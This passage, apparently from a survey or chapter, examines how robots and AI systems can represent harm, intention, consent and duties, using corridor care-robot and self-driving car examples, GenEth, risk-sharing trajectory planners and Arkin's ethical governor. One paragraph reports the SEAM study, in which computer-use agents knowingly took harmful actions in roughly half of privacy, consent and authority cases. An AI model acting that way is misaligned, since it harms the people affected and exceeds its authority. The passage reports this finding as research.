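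No trial can measure the last column directly, because no patient both takes a treatment and goes without it. Suppose a trial shows 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. Between 0% and 20% of all patients could then be people who die with treatment but would have lived without it. This range is the same for both treatments, and only knowledge of how each one works can narrow it. Similarly, an entry for expected harm in the layer needs a *causal model*, a set of equations for how actions lead to outcomes, and not just a log of past outcomes.

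Richens and colleagues also prove that designers cannot generally avoid this by choosing a better score to train on. Their proof covers any score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Under mild assumptions about what the person prefers, the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that a policy with the best possible score does needless harm, even if the system retrains under the new conditions. Harm is needless if another action would serve the person at least as well on average and harm them less. The theorem does not show how likely a particular hospital is to encounter such a change.

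Taking harm into account can reduce it greatly with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues used a model based on trial data for the drug aripiprazole to compare lower doses with the dose that had the greatest average effect. A lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the effect.

### Choosing the baseline

Harm depends on the default action, which the sensors do not detect. Suppose the robot steers around the patient in the corridor and continues its delivery. Suppose also that 30% of people in the patient's state suffer a lasting injury if nobody comes before morning, compared with 10% if staff come now, and that an early call never makes anyone worse off.

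If the default is the robot taking another corridor, the expected harm of driving past is zero, because the person fares as they would have without the robot. If the default is stopping and calling staff, the expected harm is 0.2, because 20% of people in this state suffer an injury that the default would have prevented. Both calculations use the same sensor data, action and probabilities.

Hutler and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the second baseline. The first is that a robot that has taken on a task can cause harm by leaving part of it undone, as a surgical robot does if it fails to remove a sponge. The second is their *partnership principle*, on which a person may hand a task to an autonomous robot only if they reasonably believe it will respect that person's own obligations. If a night porter would have to call for help, a hospital cannot avoid that duty by sending a robot instead.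 On either argument, the baseline comes from the robot's role, and someone has to enter it before the robot starts work.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default level of well-being, d. On their definition, an action harms a person if the person ends up below d and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The two approaches give different results when a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient turns out to have a rare, severe allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm, because the action is the same as the baseline. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, and using a default level of well-being allows them to count the case as harm.

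The default level can vary with local expectations. Beckers and colleagues suggest that a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The payment and its effect on the waiter could be the same in both places. They regard this flexibility as an advantage and offer no general method for setting the default, since reasonable people can disagree about it.

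The list of available options can also change the verdict. In one of their cases, Bob's self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, but he would need ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt. We can score Bob's outcome as 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, and set d to 1.

Suppose first that the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. Beckers and colleagues test causation by changing the action while holding some other facts fixed. Bob's car never hit the stationary vehicle. If that fact is held fixed and the car does not hit the fence, Bob is unhurt, so hitting the fence harmed him. They say an action *strictly* harms someone only if the alternative would not have left him worse off. Doing nothing would have led to the worse crash, so hitting the fence did not strictly harm Bob.

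Bob replies that, with a warning, he could have swerved around the obstacle and come back into his lane. If "warn Bob" is added to the options and he is right about his driving, the fence strictly harmed him. Footage of the crash cannot resolve the dispute, because the dispute is about something the car did not do.

Holding facts fixed also helps when a second threat would have caused the same harm. For example, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that its operators mistake for a rebel camp, when rebels nearby were about to kill the refugees. The refugees would have died anyway, so by the simple comparison the bombing did no harm. By Beckers and colleagues' method it did, because the method holds fixed the fact that the rebels never attacked.

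Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a second definition that follows particular causal paths, but Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues do not explain how to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition Beckers and colleagues propose attributes harm to some harmless actions and is intractable outside simple models, so it could not handle the continuous doses in their own drug study. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect models of harm to have few variables. That seems reasonable for a model of one robot and one patient, but less so for a model of a busy junction.

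An entry that gives only "expected harm: 0.2" is therefore incomplete. In the corridor example, it should also state the baseline (stop and call) and the options considered. Any errors in the causal model carry over into the entry. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sorts formal definitions of harm into causal and counterfactual ones, and defines the harm an AI system expects in terms of the system's internal model of the world. Adding up such entries across several people raises further problems, as Beckers et al. show in *Quantifying Harm* for the simple sum of everyone's expected harm.

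### Acts, means and side effects

Two actions can have the same outcomes for everyone but bring them about differently. John Mikhail's theory of moral judgement explains how people might represent this difference. It builds on an analogy with language that dates back to *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998). Listeners understand a sentence by giving it a grammatical structure that is not audible. In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail applies concepts from the study of language to moral intuitions, and proposes that people also give a scene a structure before they judge it.

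To convert a scene into a tree of acts, an observer first works out the order of events and which of them caused which, then identifies effects that are good or bad for somebody, and finally infers what the agent was trying to achieve. Rules apply to the tree rather than to the raw scene. One rule prohibits battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent.

Two well-known thought experiments show what the tree adds. In both, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander acts. In the side-track case, the bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one person:

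- The bystander throws a switch.
  - The trolley turns onto the side track (means).
    - The five people live (end).
    - The trolley hits and kills one person (side effect).

In the footbridge case, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path:

- The bystander pushes the man.
  - The trolley hits the man (means).
    - The trolley stops and the five people live (end).
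    - The man dies (side effect).

A layer that listed only deaths and survivors would contain the same entries for the side-track and footbridge cases: one dead and five alive. The trees differ in where the collision with the one person appears. In the side-track case, it is on a separate branch, and the five would live even if the track were empty. In the footbridge case, it is on the path from the act to the goal, so the plan fails without it.

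Under the *doctrine of double effect*, a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, if the good is great enough, but may not intend harm as a means to that end. The doctrine so permits the switch and forbids the push. Most people's intuitions agree, though Mikhail claims only that the distinction between battery as a means and battery as a side effect partly explains them. The physical shove itself may also matter to people.

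If a robot has an explicit planner, its plan already contains the tree for its own actions, so the robot does not have to guess at it. Engineers can remove a predicted effect from the plan and check whether the robot would still reach its goal. If the delivery robot nudges the person's foot to see whether they wake, the contact is a means, because the test cannot work without it. If its motor noise wakes them as it passes, the waking is a side effect. An end-to-end network has no such plan to edit, so engineers would have to reconstruct the tree from its behaviour, as they do for people.

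### Inferring what someone intends

The same movement can belong to different act trees, depending on what the person intends. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has suddenly stood up. Observers may judge the hit more harshly if it was intended than if the hand was raised only to answer a question.

Suppose the corridor camera also shows a man crouching beside the body with a hand inside its jacket. He might be checking for a heartbeat, looking for identification or stealing a wallet. The principle of aid applies only if nobody is already helping, so whether it applies here depends on what he is doing.

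One approach assumes that people choose actions that suit their aims and beliefs, and then reasons backwards from the action. Suppose 99% of people who crouch beside a patient in this hospital are helping and 1% are stealing. The man glances down the corridor before he reaches into the jacket. If 5% of helpers and 60% of thieves would do that, the probability of theft is

(0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.11.

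The glance makes theft about eleven times as likely as before, but help is still the more likely explanation. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that nearly everyone is helping, which did not come from the camera. The robot may not have to decide between the two explanations, since calling staff is sensible in either case.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making*, point out that earlier models of this kind inferred beliefs and desires but left out intentions, even though a desire alone does not separate a means from a side effect. Their model represents a decision as an influence diagram, a graph that links the agent's choice to its possible results and to what the agent values. It infers intentions by comparing the choice with what would have happened otherwise. They used it to explain quantitatively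 how people judge intention and permissibility in classic and new trolley problems.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gave a more general definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, an agent intends an effect if some other available action would have served the agent's aims at least as well had the effect been certain to happen anyway. The bystander intends to save the five people on the track, because there would be no reason to throw the switch if they were safe anyway. The bystander does not intend the collision with the person on the side track, because the bystander would still throw the switch if that person were going to be hit anyway.

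In the footbridge case, the push would be pointless if the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, so the bystander intends the collision. But if the man were certain to die of something else, the trolley would still be heading for the five, and the bystander would still have to push. The definition therefore implies that the bystander intends the man to be hit but not to die. This matches the tree and explains why Mikhail's rule concerns battery rather than killing. Many people will find this a strange description of somebody who pushes a man in front of a trolley, and critics of double effect have long made this complaint.

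Their measure of blame combines how much an action raised the chance of a bad outcome with how costly the alternative was. For an action a and an alternative a′, let δ be the amount by which a raises the probability of the outcome, or zero if it does not raise it. Let c be the extra cost of a′, or zero if a′ costs no more. With a constant N larger than any such cost, the degree of blame is

δ × (N − c) / N,

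and the final score takes whichever alternative makes this largest. Suppose a nurse walks past the person on the floor, which raises the chance of lasting injury from 10% to 30%, and stopping would have cost 15 minutes. If N is 60, the blame is 0.2 × 45/60 = 0.15. If the nurse was on the way to a cardiac arrest and the cost of stopping was equivalent to 55 minutes, it falls below 0.02. The probabilities in the formula are the agent's own, so the layer would need to represent what the nurse believed. N fixes how far a cost excuses an omission, which is a moral choice that no observation of the corridor supplies.

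Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner test their definitions on puzzling cases from the literature rather than on new experimental data. Work in psychology suggests that the definitions will only partly match how people talk. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the agent wanted and believed, so they consider a failed attempt to harm someone about as wrong as a successful one. Blame and punishment also depend on the outcome, and people blame and punish identical reckless acts more when the harm turns out to be severe. A formula that uses only the probabilities before the act cannot reproduce this difference, although one could argue that the formula is right and people are mistaken.

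The outcome of an act can change whether people judge it intentional. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, people called a side effect that damaged the environment intentional, but not one that helped it. In a study by Mark Alicke, people attributed worse mental states to a driver who was speeding home to hide cocaine than to one who was hiding an anniversary present, although the driving and the accident were the same. According to Kupfer and colleagues, people also attribute more intention to members of rival groups when given identical information.

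This is a problem for any feature extractor that learns "intends to harm" from human labels. The labels would already contain a moral verdict, sometimes a prejudiced one, and a system whose principles treat the feature as a plain fact would count that verdict twice. Kupfer and colleagues also warn that most of the experiments use short stories, cartoons or puppets, in which intentions are unusually easy to read. An autonomous system may have to judge much more ambiguous cases, such as a man crouching in a dim corridor.

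### What a single frame leaves out

Consent can change a scene morally without changing how it looks. A hand on a patient's chest is an examination if the patient agreed, and may be battery if the patient refused. Several other facts about the corridor scene are missing from the image for similar reasons.

| Fact | How it could matter in the corridor | Where the robot might find it |
|---|---|---|
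| Consent | The patient may have asked staff not to move or treat them | The care record, or the patient's answer |
| Ownership | The wallet in the crouching man's hand may be his own | Probably nowhere |
| Role | He may be a doctor, a visitor or another patient | A badge, a uniform or the staff rota |
| Promise | A ward expects urgent medicine by two o'clock | The delivery order |
| History | The person may have slipped, lain down or wandered off after sedation | Earlier video, or the care record |
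| Options not taken | A nurse may be sitting in the next room | The map and a staff location system |

A longer video can show a robot more of what happened earlier, including promises made in its presence. It does not reveal ownership, which depends on purchases, gifts and laws. Hospitals keep written records of many such facts, and a robot with access to them can add information to its representation that no camera could provide. But a record may not apply to a new situation, or may be out of date. A patient who refused an injection on Monday has not refused help after a fall on Tuesday, and patients can withdraw consent without anyone updating the database.

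Some facts determine whether others are relevant. Hutler and colleagues suggest that a robot may have to stop a small child from swallowing an object, but that a competent adult's risky behaviour may be outside its responsibility. The robot then needs to record whether a person is competent. They also doubt that robots should judge whether a patient's decision is truly autonomous, even though a human carer sometimes must. They propose instead that the robot recognise when a question is beyond it and hand the decision to a person. The layer therefore needs a value for "unknown" that is distinct from "no". In the corridor record, the entry for refusal of help should be "unknown" until someone checks, because storing "no refusal" would treat the person's silence as consent.

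### Who supplies the facts

The roboticist Gordon Briggs has objected that designers of ethical reasoning systems usually supply a description in which the people, the options and the likely consequences are already identified, and the system then works out what is permissible. He argues that producing this description is a large part of the problem and requires a theory of other minds, the ability to work out what people believe, want and intend.

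In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz argues that robots must detect morally charged situations, but expressly sets aside the perception this requires when analysing decision rules. The chapter's first rules have the form "in situation S, do A unless A is impermissible", which presupposes that the robot has recognised S. In one of the chapter's dilemmas, a care robot's patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a supervisor first, but the connection is down. It also knows that the drug would be safe. The pain is visible on the patient's face and the request is audible, but the consultation rule and the drug's safety are given to the robot as background knowledge.

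Tests of moral reasoning in language models can also specify the causal structure in advance. Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, for example, generate moral dilemmas from causal graphs. This is a good way to vary one factor at a time, but it does not test whether a system could build the graph from a camera image.

Voiklis and Malle support the second half of Briggs's objection. They describe moral cognition as the capacities to learn norms, use them to judge and decide, and communicate about violations. They ask how these capacities draw on the tools people use to make sense of one another. Excusing a broken promise, for example, usually involves understanding why the person broke it.

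Current perception systems answer part of the objection. Detectors find people, postures and objects well enough to fill in the first entries of the corridor record, and vision-language models can describe much of what is happening, though they often misjudge whether it is dangerous. Written records can supply roles and delivery promises. Neither perception nor written records directly reveal a stranger's intentions or an unrecorded refusal.

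Having the facts doesn't ensure that a system will use them. *Computer-use agents*, AI systems that operate software through its screens, can read information about consent or authority instead of inferring it from a face. *SEAM* (2026) found that agents still took the harmful action in 48% of its cases on privacy, consent and safeguarding, and in 51% of its cases on authority and eligibility, averaged over ten model configurations. The rate for the first group ranged from 17% to 83% across configurations. Among the reasoning operations compared, the average rate was highest (62%) when agents had to aggregate facts and lowest (43%) when they had to tie a fact to the right entity. According to the paper's title, the agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway", which places at least some of the error after the point where Briggs located it.

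A robot with a narrow job can avoid much of the problem. The delivery robot does not need to know why the man is crouching if it will call staff in any case, and it can ask him what he is doing. Asking reduces the need for a theory of other minds but does not remove it, because the robot still has to judge whether the person answering is in a condition to know. People with concussion, for example, sometimes insist that they are fine.

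## Moral features as numbers

A planner compares possible actions, which is easiest when the moral feature layer is a list of quantities. These can go straight into a calculation that weighs them according to the principle. Designers have built such layers for care robots and cars.

### Duties as whole numbers

Ross left the weighing of duties to human judgement. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson try to infer how to weigh duties from cases on which ethicists agree. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that does this in dialogue with an ethicist. For each action, the program records one whole number per duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if the action violates it. To compare two actions, it subtracts one list of numbers from the other.

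Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, apply the method to a robot that reminds people to take medicine. If a resident refuses a dose, the robot can notify a member of staff or accept the refusal. The duties are to minimise harm (from −1 to 1), to maximise benefit (from −2 to 2) and to respect autonomy (from −1 to 1). Write ΔH, ΔB and ΔA for the first action's value minus the second's on each duty. The learned principle ranks the first action at least as high as the second if

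ΔH ≥ 1, or ΔB ≥ 3, or (ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1).

The table applies it to three refusals, with values in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The harm and autonomy values in the first row come from the Andersons, and the other values are illustrative.

| Result of missing the dose | Notify | Accept refusal | Difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | (1, 0, −1) | (−1, 0, 1) | (2, 0, −2) | Notify |
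| Loss of some benefit | (0, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 2, −2) | Accept |
| Loss of a large benefit | (0, 2, −1) | (0, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | Notify |

In the first row, the harm difference of 2 exceeds the threshold of 1, so the loss of autonomy does not affect the result. In the second row, notifying fails every clause. Accepting the refusal reverses the signs of the differences, giving (0, −2, 2), which meets the last clause. The robot can justify notifying in the first row by citing the clause ΔH ≥ 1 and a case that supports it, such as one in which preventing harm mattered more than a resident's refusal.

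GenEth learns its thresholds by starting with values so low that any action meets them when compared with any other. It raises them until no choice that the ethicists rejected meets them. If this also excludes a choice they endorsed, the program adds a clause to the principle. In one example, an automated system must decide whether to take control from a driver. The case of a driver who changes lane to avoid an object leads to a clause that protects the driver's autonomy. The case of a driver who drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead then requires another clause, under which better lane-keeping is enough to justify taking over.

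If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or allow finer degrees of an existing one. This applies the indistinguishability argument in practice. The Andersons also cite this process to answer the complaint that their list of features is fixed, since the list grows as cases are added. However, it grows only if someone enters a case that reveals a missing feature.

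Because the program raises each threshold only as far as its cases require, it can also leave ties that nobody intended. Suppose a driver leaves the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would steer the car back towards the child. Under the principle GenEth learned from six driving cases, better lane-keeping is enough reason to prefer taking control, and better prevention of harm is enough reason to prefer leaving the driver in charge, so the principle ranks the two actions as equal. The Andersons accept that six cases cover only part of assisted driving and expect further cases to refine the result.

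Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions that tested the program's principles from four domains. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the rate is 95 of 112, or 85%. The questions also described each situation in words, so the test did not show whether a robot could work out the duty values from sensor data.

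*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes an early demonstration on a small humanoid robot in which a person supplied most of the information that determined the duty values. This overseer entered when a dose was due, how much harm could follow from missing it and how many hours the harm would take to develop, with similar entries for benefit. The robot then adjusted the duty values as time passed. One of the driving cases uses a hospital set as the GPS destination as indirect evidence that a driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, but a nurse late for a shift could have the same destination. Later work connects the principle more closely to perception, and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running the approach on both a simulated and a real robot.

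### Sharing out risk on the road

A self-driving car's choice of path affects how much risk each person nearby bears. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, represent each person's risk as a separate number. Their planner generates many candidate paths. For each path u and road user i, it multiplies the probability p of a collision by the estimated harm H at each moment, and keeps the highest value:

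Rᵢ(u) = max over time of p × H.

A neural network that predicts other road users' movements supplies the uncertainty from which the planner calculates p. The harm comes from a curve fitted to US crash records,

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area)),

where Δv is the change in velocity the person would undergo and the c terms are fitted coefficients, one of them for the area of impact. Δv is larger when the other party is heavier. There is one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. H is in effect the probability of a serious injury, so it lies between 0 and 1. The model leaves out age and gender, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against lifelong disability.

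For n road users, the planner then calculates four quantities:

- J_B = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ, the average risk
- J_E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs, a measure of inequality
- J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ ≥ 1, which represents the worst-off person
- J_R = (1/n) Σ rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ, from 0 to just under 1, is how far person i is responsible for the danger

The cost of a path's risks is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

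The published formula for J_R lacks the factor 1/n. Without it, a path could get a better score by putting a responsible person at greater risk, which Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent.

These quantities can favour different paths. Suppose a car with one passenger can pass close to a cyclist or move over towards an oncoming van. Passing close carries a 3% chance of hitting the cyclist, with harm 0.4 to the cyclist and none to the passenger. Moving over carries a 1.5% chance of hitting the van, with harm 0.6 to the passenger and 0.4 to the van driver. The cyclist's risk on the first path is 0.012. On the second path, the passenger's risk is 0.009 and the van driver's is 0.006.

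| | Pass close | Move over | Path it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk, J_B | 0.004 | 0.005 | Pass close |
| Inequality, J_E | 0.008 | 0.006 | Move over |
| Largest harm | 0.4 | 0.6 | Pass close |
| Deduction J_R if the cyclist broke a rule (r = 0.5) | 0.002 | 0 | Pass close |

In this example, every weight is 1 and, at first, nobody is responsible. If γ is 20, J_M is close to zero for both paths. The costs are 0.0120 for passing close and 0.0110 for moving over, so the car moves over. If γ is 10, J_M adds 0.006 to the cost of moving over, so the car passes close to the cyclist. It also passes close if γ is 20 and the cyclist broke a rule, because the deduction lowers that path's cost to 0.0100.

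Changing an exponent can therefore have the same effect on the decision as changing whether the cyclist broke the law. Even with equal weights, the four principles have unequal influence, because J_M depends on harm alone, while the other quantities multiply harm by a small probability.

The planner also has a *maximum acceptable risk*. It may choose a path above this limit only if no better path exists, so it will not overtake the cyclist dangerously when it could stay behind. Below the limit, it adds penalties for travel time and discomfort to J and can trade them against risk. If no path is valid, it considers only risk.

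Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios: this one with equal weights, a selfish one that minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignores risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated traffic follows fixed movements and doesn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risk values for each group, the ethical planner put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at much lower risk than the selfish planner did. The car's own risk was similar under both. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than others because a collision hurts them more.

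Part of this result is built into the comparison, since the ethical planner minimises the same risk estimates that the study uses to judge it. The harm in simulated accidents is a more independent measure and gave broadly similar results, but the advantage for pedestrians and cyclists was no longer clear. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

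### Claims of different strength

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory, which gives every road user a claim on how the car behaves instead of adding up risks across people. The claim is stronger the worse a collision would hurt that person. Each road user also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public finds it to favour someone of that kind. The paper's example ranks a child on foot highest and an adult in a vehicle lowest, although some official guidelines forbid distinctions by age.

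A *moral profile* combines claims and valences into a decision, and the car uses it only when every available action would break one of its basic duties. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the road user with the highest valence unless this puts its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

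In a worked example, the car can hit an oncoming vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall.

| Car's initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, both ways of sparing the pedestrian would put the passengers at severe risk. Hitting the wall, for instance, would change their velocity by 14.2 m/s, which exceeds the 7.78 m/s limit for a frontal collision. The altruistic profile therefore switches to minimising the passengers' expected harm, which is 2.5 if the car hits the pedestrian, 7.0 if it hits the other vehicle and 12.6 if it hits the wall. The car then hits the pedestrian, whom it would spare at the lower speed, even though the collision is more dangerous at the higher speed. The egoistic profile switches in the opposite direction.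 Evans and colleagues present the two profiles as illustrations and note that countless compromises between them are possible.

### Estimating risk from other people's positions

A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may track that driver's vehicle well and calculate a low risk, while the other driver does not know the car is there. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a planner should estimate the risk from both the car's position and the other road user's. Each estimate reflects that party's uncertainty about the other and how badly a collision would affect that party.

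Averaging the first kind of estimate over road users, and adding it up over the planned path with a discount for time, gives an *egoistic* cost J_e. Doing the same with the second kind gives an *altruistic* cost J_a. The *collective* cost is

J_c = (J_e + J_a) / 2.

The planner minimises one of these costs together with the car's deviation from its intended route and speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues ran 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 in merging traffic and 65 based on recordings from a US highway. The researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because models of what other road users expect a car to do are at an early stage. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The purely altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put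 the car at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer.

The collective planner also drove differently depending on how predictable it was to others. In one merging scenario, it sped up into a narrow gap when others had little uncertainty about its movements. When they were more uncertain, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind them.

The percentages for the car and for other road users have different starting points, so they can't be directly added or subtracted. On a separate measure of overall risk, the collective planner did at least as well as the egoistic one at every level of uncertainty, which supports the claim of an improvement. As in the 2,000-scenario study, the planner minimised the kind of risk that the experiment measured, and the other vehicles did not react to the car. This second limitation matters more here because being predictable is useful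 partly because surprised drivers may brake or swerve, and the simulated drivers never did. The second estimate also mixes the danger a person is in with how unpredictable the car seems to them.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for ignoring differences in uncertainty and in how badly a collision affects each side. The criticism is right about uncertainty but too strong about severity, because Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model does account for the two parties' masses and whether a person is inside a vehicle. Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite a 2023 comment by Kirchmair and Paulo, who object that the earlier planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other. A weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts, so opposition alone is a weak objection to it, but it does make the choice of weights more important.

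### Whether duties share a scale

The main advantage of numbers is that they can carry uncertainty into the decision. A car can give a 3% chance of hitting a cyclist less weight than a 30% chance, without having to decide whether the collision will happen. Numbers also suit planners, which commonly minimise an objective function already. And because a ranking identifies the best available action, it can lead a robot to give aid as well as avoid doing wrong, as the Andersons point out.

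GenEth has only part of this advantage. The Andersons treat time and probability as "meta-features", which affect the value of a feature but do not belong in the principle. Some other component must therefore turn a 10% chance of serious harm into a whole number before GenEth's principle can use it.

A weighted sum also assumes that everything it contains can be traded off at fixed rates. If respecting a refusal has a weight, then a large enough gain on some other duty will outweigh it, but a person may reasonably deny that any amount of convenience could. The Andersons reply that their principles don't use a single set of weights. They say they proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture the relations between duties, which is why GenEth learns clauses instead. Their six driving cases don't demonstrate this, however, because a simple sum gives the right verdict on all six if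 lane-keeping and preventing harm to people each have a weight of 2, and avoiding collisions, respecting autonomy and keeping to the speed limit each have a weight of 1.

GenEth's clauses still depend on a scale *within* each duty. Subtraction treats the step from −1 to 0 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, although losing an existing benefit may matter more than gaining an extra one. Because GenEth learns its thresholds from cases, stretching the whole scale evenly and relearning them would leave its verdicts unchanged, but stretching only part of the scale could change the verdict on a new case.

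For cars, Geisslinger and colleagues include only physical injury to people in their risk terms and exclude property damage, so a common scale is easier to defend. This approach works for collisions but would not help a care robot compare an injury with a broken promise. Evans and colleagues avoid adding up claims across people, but their thresholds produce abrupt reversals like the one between 7.5 and 15 m/s.

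### Judgements inside weights and curves

Value judgements enter these systems through more than the weights. The exponent γ determined which path the car took past the cyclist. The collective cost counts the car's risk as much as the average of everyone else's, so in heavy traffic each person outside the car contributes only a small share of the total. In the valence example, the harm formula gives 15.7 to a pedestrian hit at 14.1 m/s and 15.8 to passengers who hit a wall at 14.2 m/s, although the passengers have a car around them. Evans and colleagues call the vulnerability constant behind these figures imperfect. An error in that constant is factual, but it can change who gets hurt, as a moral weight can.

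Geisslinger and colleagues reply that they leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk open, to be set by a social consensus informed by studies of what road users prefer. They also observe that speed limits already trade safety against mobility without stating how much of one is given up for the other, so an explicit number makes public debate easier. Evans and colleagues similarly treat the choice of profile and valences as ways for people to control the car. The Andersons go further and hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

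These replies are convincing for weights, whose meaning non-experts can discuss, but less so for exponents and injury curves, since few people could say what γ should be. Designers could instead publish the decisions each setting leads to, such as whether the car would pass close to the cyclist or move towards the van, and ask people to judge those.

### The reason behind a number

A resident might refuse medicine because of its side effects, because of religious beliefs or because the robot interrupted a conversation. If overriding the refusal scores −1 for autonomy in each case, the principle must treat them alike. The Andersons can answer that GenEth's verdicts come with a clause and the cases behind it, which explain more than a total alone. They can also answer that if ethicists judged the refusals differently, the contradiction would require a new feature. Both answers depend on the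 cases people have entered, and a precedent about side effects would be a poor justification for overriding a religious refusal.

In an example from Noah Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, and minimises harm, will choose the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is likely to suffer less. The harm estimate is lower because the rider took precautions, but the number does not include this reason. A policy of hitting the better-protected rider would also discourage people from wearing helmets. Evans and colleagues suggest that designers could leave helmets out of the calculation, or use research on public attitudes to reflect the problem in the valences.

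Responsibility raises the same difficulty. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly differs morally from one who is running for their life, but their planner could give both the same rᵢ. They reply that a car can have only limited information, and that imperfect ethical software is better than leaving ethics out. That is reasonable for a decision the car must make in a moment. It is less satisfactory for a later investigation, because the log could show that the pedestrian's responsibility was 0.5 but not that someone was chasing them.

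## Moral features as logical statements

In some systems, the layer between perception and action is a set of statements, each held true or false, and principles are rules written in terms of these statements. The corridor robot's principle of aid already has this form. A statement such as "someone is chasing the pedestrian" can record a reason that a responsibility score leaves out.

### Blocking actions that break a rule

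Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which he presented with two colleagues in 2009, is an action filter for military robots. It checks any lethal force the robot's software proposes before the hardware can carry it out. One process converts sensor data, mission instructions and outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark". A second process applies stored rules to these assertions. The rules are prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission orders, and obligations, which come from the orders. The robot may use force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it, and a further calculation then limits harm to bystanders.

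If the governor blocks an action, it reports the rule responsible to the planner and the human operator. Each rule has a plain-language description, so the operator can read the reason. Commanders can also switch a mission rule on or off without changing the others.

The rules need definite facts, but perception supplies a class and a degree of certainty for each object. The governor treats a classification as true if its certainty is above a threshold set before the mission. If the threshold is 0.9 and a rule has four independent conditions, each with a probability just above 0.9, the governor treats all four as true, although the chance that all of them hold is about 0.9⁴, or 66%.

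If certainty is too low, Arkin's design withholds force and can try to get better evidence. This is a sensible default for a weapon, because wrongly withholding force is usually safer than wrongly using it. Doing nothing when in doubt would work badly for the corridor robot, because it would leave the person on the floor.

### Statements about what would happen

Arkin's assertions mostly describe the present. The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues proposed a *consequence engine*, which simulates each available action before the robot acts and applies rules to the predicted outcome. The statements in the layer then describe several possible futures, one for each action. In the corridor, they might look like this:

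| Action | Predicted state after ten seconds | Predicted state after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on | The wheel has crushed a hand | The person is injured and alone |
| Take a detour | Nothing has touched the person | The person is alone |
| Stop and call staff | Nothing has touched the person | A nurse has examined the person |

A rule against contact can now exclude the first action before it happens. The engine also compares alternatives, which most definitions of harm require. But if it simulates only ten seconds, the detour and the call produce the same statement about the person, so no rule based on these statements can require the call. The length of the simulation, like the list of features, therefore limits which duties the robot can follow.

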